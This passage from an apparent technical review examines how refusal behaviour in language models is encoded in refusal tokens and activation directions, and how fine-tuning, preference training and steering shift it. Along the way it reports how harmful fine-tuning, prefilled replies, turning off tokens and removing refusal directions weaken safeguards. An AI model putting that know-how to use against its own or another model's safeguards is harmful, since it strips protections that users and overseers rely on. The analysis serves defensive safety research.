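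Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that safe behaviour depends strongly on these few tokens. The first result supports this, but the second supports it less than they suggest, since more than half of the harmful prompts still failed to get a harmful answer without any of the 50 tokens. A model can decline using different words. Likewise, a model whose refuse token is suppressed may begin with the respond token and then politely decline. The forum post recommends training the model to refuse the most dangerous requests even when the token is absent, because anyone with full access to the model can switch the token off. By that reasoning, the polite refusal would be an advantage for those requests.

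### After preference training

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Jain and colleagues compare adding refusal examples during supervised fine-tuning with adding them during DPO, but they don't apply DPO to a model that already has refusal tokens and then retest its thresholds.

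The closest evidence concerns a reset token. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to write this token after an unsafe beginning and then start over. The software deletes everything before the token. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma wrote it only 2.4% of the time on safety test prompts, and Llama only 0.2%. After DPO, the rates were 60.6% and 49.9%.

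With no change of bias, the same token went from almost never appearing to appearing about half the time after DPO, so a threshold chosen after supervised fine-tuning would have been useless. The token was still linked to the model's behavior, though. Zhang and colleagues found that replies written after a reset were almost always safe, and that a negative logit bias still reduced the number of resets. With a bias of −5, which divides the token's odds by about 148, Llama kept most of its safety and ran nearly as fast as a model without resets.

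The strongest bias, −20, divides the token's odds by about 485 million and should almost eliminate it. With this bias, Llama gave unsafe replies about 3% of the time, twice as often as with no bias. The comparison model, which had the same training without resets, gave them 5.2% of the time. Part of what Llama learned evidently no longer depended on the token, so turning a token down doesn't fully undo that training.

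Zhang and colleagues included the reset token in their preference pairs so that DPO would change how often the model used it. Ordinary preference data would contain no such tokens, so DPO may teach a model with refusal tokens to start its replies without either the refuse or the respond token. The developer could still force one of the two at the start of each reply, choosing between them by their relative probability, but it would be safer to add the tokens to the preference data as well.

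### After fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning can unintentionally lower the probability of refusing. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on school maths problems with some harmful examples mixed in. The average probability of their 50 safety tokens on harmful prompts fell with each round of training, and so did the share of safe replies. The safety tokens are ordinary words, not trained refusal tokens, but the result suggests that fine-tuning can change how likely a model is to begin a refusal.

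Their remedy penalizes the model during fine-tuning when its probabilities for these tokens move away from those of the original model, while leaving the probabilities of other tokens mostly free to change. Applying the penalty to all tokens did not work well, because a weak penalty failed to protect refusals and a strong one kept the model from learning the new task.

Sel and colleagues did something similar for special tokens, in a much harsher test. They took a Gemma 2 9B model that already had their correction tokens and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples for 25 rounds. Wherever the original model gave these tokens a combined probability above 1%, the training held the fine-tuned model to the original probabilities. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the attacker wrote the beginning of the reply.

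| Test | Before fine-tuning | After, correction tokens protected | After, only the opening tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, 300 harmful prompts | 5.7% | 7.7% | 80.3% |
| Sel and colleagues' own 100 examples | 9% | 12% | 28% |

With protection, the tokens kept working almost as well as before. The last column comes from an older method that keeps only the first few tokens of each reply close to the original model. It leaves the correction tokens further into the reply largely free to change, and on HEx-PHI they evidently stopped working. The comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned without protection. Sel and colleagues also didn't try a higher logit bias on the failed model, so it is unclear whether it had lost the ability to correct itself or had only become less likely to start.

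Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, come closest to testing a stored token on a changed model. Their red flag token marks harmful content and can appear anywhere in a reply. For comparison, they also trained a model to write the flag only at the first position, adapting Jain and colleagues' design. They saved each version as a LoRA module, a small set of weight changes that can be added to a model later. They then fine-tuned the original Llama 3.2 3B on about 100 harmful examples and added the modules to the fine-tuned model.

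After the harmful fine-tuning, the flexible flag still detected harmful replies with a reasonable number of false alarms. The fixed flag did clearly worse at every threshold, which means it had lost much of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and no new T could fix that. Adding its module several times over didn't help either. The two versions had performed almost equally well before the fine-tuning, so a test on the original model would not have revealed the difference.

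Two things limit how far this applies to refusal tokens. The flag marks harm, and nothing in its training ties it to a refusal. The two versions also differ in more than the flag's position, because only the flexible one had extra training terms that kept its other predictions close to the original model's. Position is still a plausible cause, because fine-tuning on harmful examples teaches the model to begin its replies by complying, and the fixed flag can appear only at the start of a reply.

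Xhonneux and colleagues also removed the refusal direction from their models' activations. The flag still appeared in Llama 3.2 3B but failed in Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5. So in at least some models, a trained token can depend on something other than the direction that Arditi and colleagues found. An update that weakens one of the two controls might leave the other intact.

None of these studies tests model merging, which combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Merging could especially damage a special token. Llama models come with unused vocabulary entries that developers can assign to such tokens, and if only one of the merged models has learned to use an entry, averaging would dilute the entry's learned values with the other model's untrained ones. This is a guess based on how merging works, but it is easy to check.

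### A lost link or a wrong threshold

If a model starts refusing too little after an update, it may no longer associate the refuse token with refusing, or it may give the token a lower probability than before. Its responses alone don't show which of these happened.

Suppose fine-tuning divides the odds of the refuse token by ten for every prompt. The three prompts from the first example would then have these probabilities.

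| Prompt | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|
| Forged prescription | 0.70 | 0.189 |
| Neighbour's meal | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Frozen program | 0.15 | 0.017 |

The order of the prompts hasn't changed, but with the old threshold of 0.2 the model now answers all three and seems to have lost its refusals. Dividing the odds of the threshold by ten as well gives T = 0.024, and the model again refuses the first two prompts and answers the third. In practice the shift will differ from prompt to prompt, so the developer should use labelled prompts to find the new threshold. This takes little computation because the model only has to produce one probability per prompt, without writing a reply.

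To test the link, the developer ignores the probabilities and forces the token. The model responds to the same prompts twice, starting once with the refuse token and once with the respond token, and the developer counts the refusals each time.

| Forced tokens | Probabilities on labelled prompts | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| still decide the reply | shifted, but in the same order | choose a new threshold |
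| still decide the reply | harmful and harmless prompts mixed up | retrain with labelled replies, including near misses |
| make little difference | any | retrain the link between token and reply |

The case in the middle row is the easiest to overlook because the token still produces refusals on command, so a quick check looks fine. But the model no longer generates the token for the right prompts. A developer could instead use a separate classifier to decide which prompts to refuse, as O'Brien and colleagues did for clamping, and use the token only to trigger the refusal.

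Developers need to check the threshold even when they move the same method to a different model. Xhonneux and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 but 0.01 for Mistral 7B. Using 0.01 for Llama would have missed every reply in which the flag's probability peaked between 0.001 and 0.01.

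## Eleven kinds of refusal, and whether they share one direction

Developers can train a separate refusal token for each category of refusal. Steering usually uses a single vector, which researchers compute from harmful prompts and treat as representing refusal in general. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, a stored vector may cover only some of the refusals a developer wants to control, and an update to the model may move some directions but not others.

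In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B Chat. Seven concern safety or content policy: crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and three broader sets from WildGuard, XSTest and CoCoNot. The other four are CoCoNot's incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests, which a model should decline for reasons other than harm. For each category, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts it should refuse and on 32 harmless ones, measured at the token just before the reply, and scaled the result to length 1.

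### How similar the directions are

Joad and colleagues report that the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma, the only model for which they give the full comparison. The average over all 55 pairs is 0.55, but the range is wide.

| Pair of categories in Gemma 2 9B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech, crime | 0.92 |
| Professional advice, crime | 0.80 |
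| Indeterminate, unsupported | 0.80 |
| Humanizing, crime | 0.41 |
| Humanizing, WildGuard's unsafe prompts | 0.23 |
| Incomplete, XSTest | −0.06 |

The seven safety categories form one group and the other four form a second. Sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories, because directions from fresh samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. Chance can't explain the similarities either, since random directions would have cosines close to 0.

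### Adding them has nearly the same effect

The researchers then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At a strength of 100, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. This alone is weak evidence that the directions are alike, because a strong enough push makes the model refuse everything, which hides any differences between them. Weaker pushes are more informative. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

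| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Humanizing | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 |
| Unsupported | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 |
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 |

At strength 30, the crime direction causes far more over-refusal than the humanizing direction. But the humanizing direction at strength 60 gives almost the same result as the crime direction at 30, with the model refusing 66% of harmless prompts in both cases and 100% or 98% of harmful ones. The two directions give nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, although their cosine is only 0.41 and the humanizing direction needs about twice the strength.

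Joad and colleagues say that the unsteered model refuses half of each group, but steering towards refusal can hardly have cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 22%, so the run probably started from different rates. If Gemma already refused nearly 95% of the harmful prompts, the directions had little room to differ in their effect on those prompts.

The one clear failure was in Qwen, where adding the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they had started. The other ten directions raised both rates to 90% or more.

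Removing a category's direction has much less effect than adding it. In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, and for eight of the 11 categories it turned fewer than 2%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories turned 46% into answers, on average over five random samples. (The main results table gives 81%, but according to the appendix this is the best of five samples under a stricter choice of prompts.) Each direction can therefore cause refusals without being necessary for them, which is good news for steering towards refusal.

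### Each direction changes the stated reason

The refusals differ more in the reasons given than in how often they occur. Joad and colleagues steered the models on 25 harmful prompts per direction, all of which the models already refused, and had a language model classify the reasons in the responses.

With the humanizing and unsupported directions, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal. With the incomplete direction, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals, and with the crime direction, it called the request harmful or illegal in 88%. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it said under the humanizing direction that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing, and under the incomplete direction that it couldn't understand the question. The effect was weaker in Llama, where safety remained the most common reason under the humanizing direction,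 at 48%.

These differences could come from the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. To check, the researchers rewrote each category's prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the direction. Turning unsafe requests into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. In three other rewrites, refusals giving the intended reason rose by only 4 to 7, and in the last two they fell slightly. Topic clearly doesn't explain all of the differences, but the evidence that the directions mainly reflect reasons for refusing comes largely from one rewrite out of six.

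Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ran a more closely controlled test in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, using ten questions about Gemma 2 9B itself, such as what its system prompt is, that the model already declines to answer. They added the difference in means between harmful and neutral prompts, at twice its original length. This raised the frequency of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions.

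Khindkar and Povarova also tried the reverse, adding a direction for questions about the model to harmful prompts. Phrases such as "as an AI" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They describe this effect as about ten times weaker, but the increase of 2.5 is about a third of the 7.8 in the first experiment. This comparison is also rough, because the two word lists differ in length and content. In an earlier part of the study, the model warned that learning Spanish is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor" after the researchers raised the features linked to harmful prompts.

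Training may separate the categories further. Khindkar and Povarova cite work by Alagharu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a model with a refusal token for each category, obtained separable directions, and used them to control several kinds of refusal. A developer might have separate controls in such a model, while ordinary chat models seem to offer only one.

### Shared features behind different directions

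Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different directions act alike. For each category, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. Steering with the average of the top ten features' directions reproduced most of the effect. At the highest strength, Gemma refused between 71% and 100% of harmful prompts, depending on the category, and between 65% and 100% of harmless ones.

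Their explanation is that every refusal direction combines a core of shared features with a few specific to its category. The core pushes the model towards refusing, and the specific features shape the wording. The shared features include ones that GPT-4 labelled as harmful content requests and prohibited content. The specific features include ones for drawing pictures (unsupported requests), exact predictions of the future (humanizing requests) and anonymous threats (hate speech).

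This account fits the steering results, but the evidence for a large core is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each category's top 1,000 features in Gemma at layer 20 and report that 893 are on all 11 lists. That can't be right, because those 893 would also have to be on both the XSTest list and the list for CoCoNot's safety requests, which share only 767 features in the researchers' own pairwise comparison. Each list also probably includes many features that have little to do with refusal, since an SAE of this size at layer 20 has about 91 features active per token, according to Khindkar and Povarova. Overlap among the top ten features, the ones used for steering, would be a better test.

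The labels may also be misleading. GPT-4 labelled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" when given examples about crime, and gave it a label about transcribing attached media when given unsupported requests. The feature responds to both kinds of prompt, but GPT-4 received examples from only one category at a time, so its labels would have differed even if the feature represented something common to both, such as a request the model can't fulfil.

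### Harm and refusal

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm instead of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova cite evidence from Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. Yeo and colleagues had also found separate SAE features for the two.

Joad and colleagues provide a useful check in an appendix, where they compare directions from different pairs of groups in Gemma:

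- harmful prompts the model refused, minus harmless ones it answered (close to the method of Arditi and colleagues)
- harmful prompts it refused, minus harmful ones it answered (the method in *AlphaSteer*)
- harmless prompts it refused, minus harmless ones it answered.

If all three methods measured only refusal, they would give about the same direction, but Arditi and colleagues' direction and *AlphaSteer*'s have a cosine of only 0.47. The direction from harmless prompts has a cosine of about 0.10 with Arditi and colleagues' and 0.28 with *AlphaSteer*'s. Models refuse few harmless prompts, so this direction is noisier, and repeated estimates of it agree less well (0.77). But averaging over the repeats raises the cosine of 0.10 only to 0.12, so noise is not the main reason it is low.

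The usual refusal vector therefore seems to represent harmfulness to a large extent, and it has little in common with the difference between harmless prompts a model wrongly refuses and those it answers. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal may need a vector computed from over-refusals. This also complicates comparisons between two versions of a model, because Arditi and colleagues' procedure selects the best token position separately for each model. If it selects a different position after an update, the old vector could represent mostly harmfulness and the new one mostly refusal. The low cosine similarity between them would then result mostly from the change in position rather than from drift.

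### Cones, and different vectors with the same circuits

Averaging gives one direction per set of prompts. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, describes a search that uses gradients to look for whole regions of directions that control refusal. The regions are cones. A cone consists of all the vectors

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0,

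where v₁ to vₖ are at right angles to one another. The weights can't be negative because subtracting one of these vectors would weaken refusal. For a set of vectors to count as a refusal cone, every mixture has to work, and not only the vectors it was built from. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by drawing 256 vectors from each cone and checking how removing them affected refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

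Any two of the unit vectors that span such a cone have a cosine of 0, and both control refusal. The sum of five of them has length √5, so its cosine with each one is 1/√5, or about 0.45. That is close to the typical cosine between the category directions in Gemma, so those directions could easily lie in one cone, though nobody has shown that they do.

Removing v₁ may change how strongly the model responds to v₂ even when the two vectors are at right angles, because the later layers are not linear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter standard, representational independence, which accounts for such effects, and report refusal directions that meet it.

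Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that one direction controls safety refusals about as well as five. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because any direction in the cone should be enough. They also found that different ways of extracting a direction worked about equally well, except for principal component analysis (PCA) in Llama 3.1 8B. All three of their methods worked in Qwen2.5 3B. PCA probably failed in Llama because they subtracted each harmless activation from a harmful one and applied PCA to the differences. PCA starts by subtracting the mean of its inputs, which in this case is the usual refusal vector. CAST also uses PCA, but on the examples themselves, so it keeps the contrast between harmful and harmless examples. The other two methods keep the mean, so they may have found almost the same direction in Llama.

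*What Drives Representation Steering?*, by Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, gives the clearest evidence that vectors with low cosines can perform the same function. For both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they obtained three refusal vectors at the same layer. One was a difference in means. They trained the second to make the model predict sample replies, and the third to make it prefer one kind of reply over another. The cosines between vectors from the same model were only 0.10 to 0.42.

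The researchers next traced each vector's circuit, the set of connections between the model's components that carries the vector's effect. To test a circuit, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the difference-in-means vector's effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%.

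Cheng and colleagues then set entries of the vectors to zero, starting with those their analysis suggested mattered least. They could zero about 85% of the entries in Gemma and 96% in Llama and keep most of the effect. The three vectors shared far more of their remaining entries than chance would predict. Two vectors can therefore look very different because most of their entries have little effect.

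### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

The studies all find that several directions can make a model refuse, but they differ on whether non-safety refusals depend on the same direction as safety refusals.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, makes the strongest case for a common direction. They wrote 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, and another asks for something unsafe or private. Each of these two has a control with nearly the same wording that the model should answer. A set might ask for the phone numbers of a fictional person, a real private person and two harmless targets. Subtracting the controls gives one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were closest,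 their cosine similarity was 0.71 to 0.79 in three chat models, and slightly lower after extra training on both kinds of refusal.

Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them. That sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine c, each has a component of

√((1 + c) / 2)

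along the halfway direction. For c = 0.75 this is 0.94, and even for two vectors at right angles it is 0.71.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell each kind of prompt from its controls. The one trained on unsafe prompts classified 80% to 86% of knowledge prompts and controls correctly. The one trained on knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the last layers, where the safety direction favoured words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The researchers conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then selects the reason. This fits the account of a shared core plus features for wording.

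For Gemma, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.71, while Joad and colleagues' average between a safety category and a non-safety one is 0.42. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Son and colleagues matched the wording of their prompts and reported the layer with the highest cosine, whereas Joad and colleagues used a general pool of harmless prompts and one fixed layer. The models may also have treated the knowledge prompts as unsafe, since a request for a fictional person's phone number resembles a request for private data.

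In contrast, Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that removing the safety directions did little to suppress refusals when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. The model is then following an instruction, so it may well use a different mechanism from when it refuses unsafe or unanswerable requests.

They also concluded that these instructed refusals have a richer geometry, because even five directions failed to control them. A simpler explanation is that they found these directions using activations from the end of complete replies, when the model had already refused or answered. Such directions may represent having refused, which is of limited use for changing a decision made earlier. In Llama, using more than three directions brought little further improvement, so having too few directions was probably not the problem.

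### What a low cosine says about an old vector

Suppose a developer recomputes the refusal vector after an update and finds that its cosine similarity to the stored one is 0.4. Even with a similarity this low, the stored vector may still work, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors, while the effect of steering depends on the part that later layers respond to.

If a model's later layers respond only to the first number in a three-number vector, then (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both push the model towards refusal by 3 units, even though their cosine is only 9/25, or 0.36. In the same model, (1, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but the first pushes towards refusal by 1 unit and the second has no effect.

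More generally, let w be the direction that the updated model's later layers respond to. If the new vector is at an angle A to w and the old vector is at an angle B to the new one, then the angle between the old vector and w is between |A − B| and A + B. If A is 60 degrees and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.4 (so B is about 66 degrees), the range is 6 to 126 degrees. The old vector could be more effective than the new one, or it could push the model away from refusal. The developer can't determine which from the cosine alone.

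These results don't show that old vectors usually survive an update. The researchers always fitted each vector to the model they steered, and Cheng and colleagues compared circuits within a single version of each model. The cones were also found by searching for directions that work, and there is no reason to expect the old vector to lie inside a cone after an update.

Cosines between refusal directions are especially hard to interpret when the directions come from different prompts. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions computed in Gemma from XSTest with ones computed in the same model from a large pool of other prompts. Both sets contrasted refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, yet the average cosine between them was 0.70. A developer who measures drift should therefore use the same prompts, layer and token position for both versions of the model.

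Any test of the old vector on the new model should cover several strengths. At strength 30, the humanizing direction looks much weaker than the crime direction, but at strength 60 the two have nearly the same effect.

Someone also has to read the replies, because an automatic count could record a reply as a refusal even when it invites the user to try again. If the stored vector now acts like the direction for incomplete requests, for example, the model may answer a question about making a weapon by saying it doesn't understand and asking for more context.

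## How post-training changes the refusal direction

Most steering studies compute a vector on the same model they steer. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took vectors from base models and added them to the chat models trained from those bases, which they call forward transfer. Backward transfer is from the chat model to its base. If forward transfer worked, a developer could compute a vector once on the base model and reuse it on every chat model trained from that base.

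Du and colleagues found that a vector for truthfulness transfers forward almost perfectly, while a vector for refusal mostly doesn't.

### Truthfulness as a comparison

The truthfulness vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements about simple subjects, such as which country a city is in. The model is given four labelled examples and then a new statement to label true or false. Adding the vector should make it label a false statement true, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

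To score this, Du and colleagues let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the score is

effect = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before),

which is the share of the possible change that steering achieved. If steering moves P from −0.9 to 0.7, the effect is 1.6/1.9, or 0.84.

Each test used one of six sets of statements, with a truthfulness vector computed from the other five. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model's own vector had effects between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's vector between 0.66 and 0.90. The base vector did slightly better on five of the six sets. In Mistral 7B, the effects of the two vectors never differed by more than 0.02. The truthfulness directions of the base and chat models also had high cosine similarity.

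Post-training doesn't disrupt every direction in a model. When the refusal vector fails to transfer, the cause must be something more specific to refusal or to how the researchers measured it.

### The refusal vector

For refusal, Du and colleagues followed the method of Arditi and colleagues. They added each vector at strength 1 while the model answered 100 harmless prompts, and removed that vector's direction while the model answered 100 harmful ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a typical refusal phrase.

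The experiments used Meta's Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model using only supervised fine-tuning. The figures are percentages of prompts refused.

| Model steered | Source of the vector | Harmless prompts, vector added | Harmful prompts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | no steering | 1 | 21 |
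| | itself | 59 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | no steering | 1 | 99 |
| | itself | 100 | 79 |
| | Llama base | 85 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | no steering | 0 | 98 |
| | itself | 100 | 1 |
| | Tülu 3 SFT | 98 | 36 |
| | Llama base | 8 | 95 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | no steering | 3 | 85 |
| | itself | 68 | 4 |
| | Qwen base | 27 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | no steering | 2 | 98 |
| | itself | 75 | 0 |
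| | Gemma base | 9 | 87 |

The base model's vector had almost no effect in Llama Instruct and Gemma. Du and colleagues describe the cosine similarity between the Llama base direction and the two post-trained directions as very low, and conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

Their conclusion fits Qwen less well. Adding the base vector had a much weaker effect than adding the chat model's own, but removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat direction did. The chat model evidently still relied on much the same direction as its base. However, this is only one model, and at 500 million parameters it is by far the smallest of the group, so it is weak evidence for an exception.

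Tülu is also unusual, because the base vector made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model prone to refusing and that the preference training in Instruct then reduces this tendency. But Instruct wasn't trained from Tülu, and the two models had different developers and training data, so the difference could just as well come from the data.

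### Possible causes other than a changed direction

The similarity in Llama may be low partly because the vectors came from different token positions, a problem described in the previous section. Du and colleagues took all three Llama vectors from layer 11, but the base vector came from the fourth-last token of the prompt, Tülu's from the second-last and Instruct's from the last.

In Gemma, however, the base vector failed even though both vectors came from the last token at layer 23, so a difference in position can't explain the whole result.

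Strength 1 may also have been too low for the base vector. A base model that seldom refuses may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by a shorter distance, which would make its difference in means shorter and its effect on the chat model too weak. Length isn't the only problem, because removing a direction doesn't depend on the vector's length, and removing the base direction also failed in Llama Instruct and Gemma. But Joad and colleagues found that a direction can cause refusals without being necessary for them, so adding the base vector at a higher strength might still have worked.

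### Between two post-trained models

The most useful result for someone updating a chat model is that Tülu's vector, with no change of strength, made Llama Instruct refuse 98% of harmless prompts, compared with 100% for Instruct's own vector. It did so even though two different organisations had post-trained the models, from the same base model, on different data.

The two vectors were not fully interchangeable. Removing Tülu's direction from Instruct left 36% of refusals on harmful prompts in place, while removing Instruct's own direction left 1%. This suggests that Instruct's refusals depend partly on something Tülu's vector doesn't capture. Tülu's vector could still trigger refusals in Instruct, which is what matters for steering towards refusal.

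This result comes from only one pair of models and 100 prompts. Du and colleagues also tested the two vectors only at strength 1, so they would have missed any difference between the vectors at lower strengths.

### Why transfer can work in one direction only

Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in its base model, but they did not test this backward transfer themselves. The result is plausible because Arditi and colleagues found that the base model's activations on harmful prompts already line up with the chat model's refusal direction.

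The asymmetry must come from how each model's later layers respond, because the cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order and so can't explain it.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for an upcoming refusal. The base model's refusal vector is (3, 0) and the chat model's is (3, 6), so their cosine similarity is 0.45. The base model refuses when the harm number exceeds 2, and the chat model refuses when the refusal number exceeds 4. A harmless prompt starts at (0, 0). Adding the chat model's vector moves it to (3, 6), which makes either model refuse. Adding the base model's vector moves it to (3, 0), which makes only the base model refuse.

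In this picture, post-training keeps the old component and adds a new one that refusal comes to depend on. This would also explain why the features that Galichin and colleagues chose on a base model failed in the chat model. But post-training does not always make refusal depend on a new component, since Llama's base vector worked well in Tülu.

Factual knowledge transfers better in the opposite direction, from the base model to the chat model. When Du and colleagues copied activations from a base model into its chat model, the chat model could usually still use the facts encoded in them, but copying from the chat model to the base model often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones that the base model can't use.

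### When the direction appears

A chat model goes through several stages of post-training, so comparing only the first and last models can't show which stage changed the direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examines successive versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers release the versions from intermediate stages. After pretraining, OLMo goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

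The base version seldom refused, and removing its measured direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts and had a direction that affected refusal. Removing this direction had a larger effect in the later versions, but the directions stayed similar in length and closely aligned with the final one.

For OLMo, supervised fine-tuning created most of the final direction, and the later stages mainly changed how much refusal depended on it. This suggests that a vector computed at one late stage might still work at the next. However, the study recomputed the direction at each stage, so it didn't test reusing a stored vector.

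### Three ways to teach refusal

The versions of OLMo differ in both training method and training data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, tries to isolate the effect of the method. They trained each of three starting models (Llama 3.1 8B base, Gemma 2 9B base and Qwen3 8B) in three ways, producing nine models.

- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate sample replies.
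- Fine-tuning with reasoning used sample replies that first explain why the request is safe or harmful. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) used pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.

ORPO combines imitation and preference training in one stage. It takes the usual loss for imitating the preferred reply and adds a penalty,

0.1 × log(1 + o₋/o₊),

where o₊ and o₋ are the odds that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected reply. If both have the same odds, the logarithm is 0.69. If the preferred reply has nine times the odds of the rejected one, it is only 0.11. The model can therefore lower its loss by making bad replies less likely as well as by making good ones more likely.

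The first two methods both used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs rejected replies, so Nguyen and colleagues built a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. They describe the training data as matched, but this is true only of the first two methods, so differences between ORPO and the other two could partly reflect the data.

The three methods produced very different behaviour. Each cell shows the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that got a harmful reply, then the percentage of 250 safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

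| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

Most of these models are much worse than commercial chat models. Supervised fine-tuning made Llama refuse well over half of the safe prompts, yet nearly half of the jailbreaks still worked on it. Results from these lightly trained models may not hold for commercial models that have been through several large rounds of post-training.

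### How the directions diverge

Nguyen and colleagues computed the refusal direction for every model and layer as the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, using 256 pairs. In all three model families, supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning each turned the direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. The directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning.

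In Gemma, all three refusal directions partly reconverged in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions then fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions reconverged in the middle layers, but the reasoning version's direction did not. Llama's directions reconverged least.

Sampling noise explains little of this divergence. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from fresh samples of the prompts, the cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where it was 0.7 to 0.8. But they trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much two runs of the same training method would differ, and part of the divergence could come from chance in training. Chance is a weaker explanation for the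 grouping, because if the closest pair in each family were random, all three families would have the same closest pair only one time in nine.

As expected, ORPO resembles supervised fine-tuning, since part of its loss trains the model to imitate the preferred reply. Both methods teach the model to start refusing or answering immediately.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that training on explanations creates a distinct pathway to refusal. The timing of the measurement may be a simpler explanation. Gemma's reasoning version begins its replies to both harmful and harmless prompts with a block of reasoning. A vector measured at the end of the prompt, just before that block, may therefore represent the prompt's harmfulness more than an upcoming refusal.

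Timing can't be the full explanation, because Llama's reasoning version sometimes refuses a direct harmful request without any visible reasoning, and its refusal direction is also distinct.

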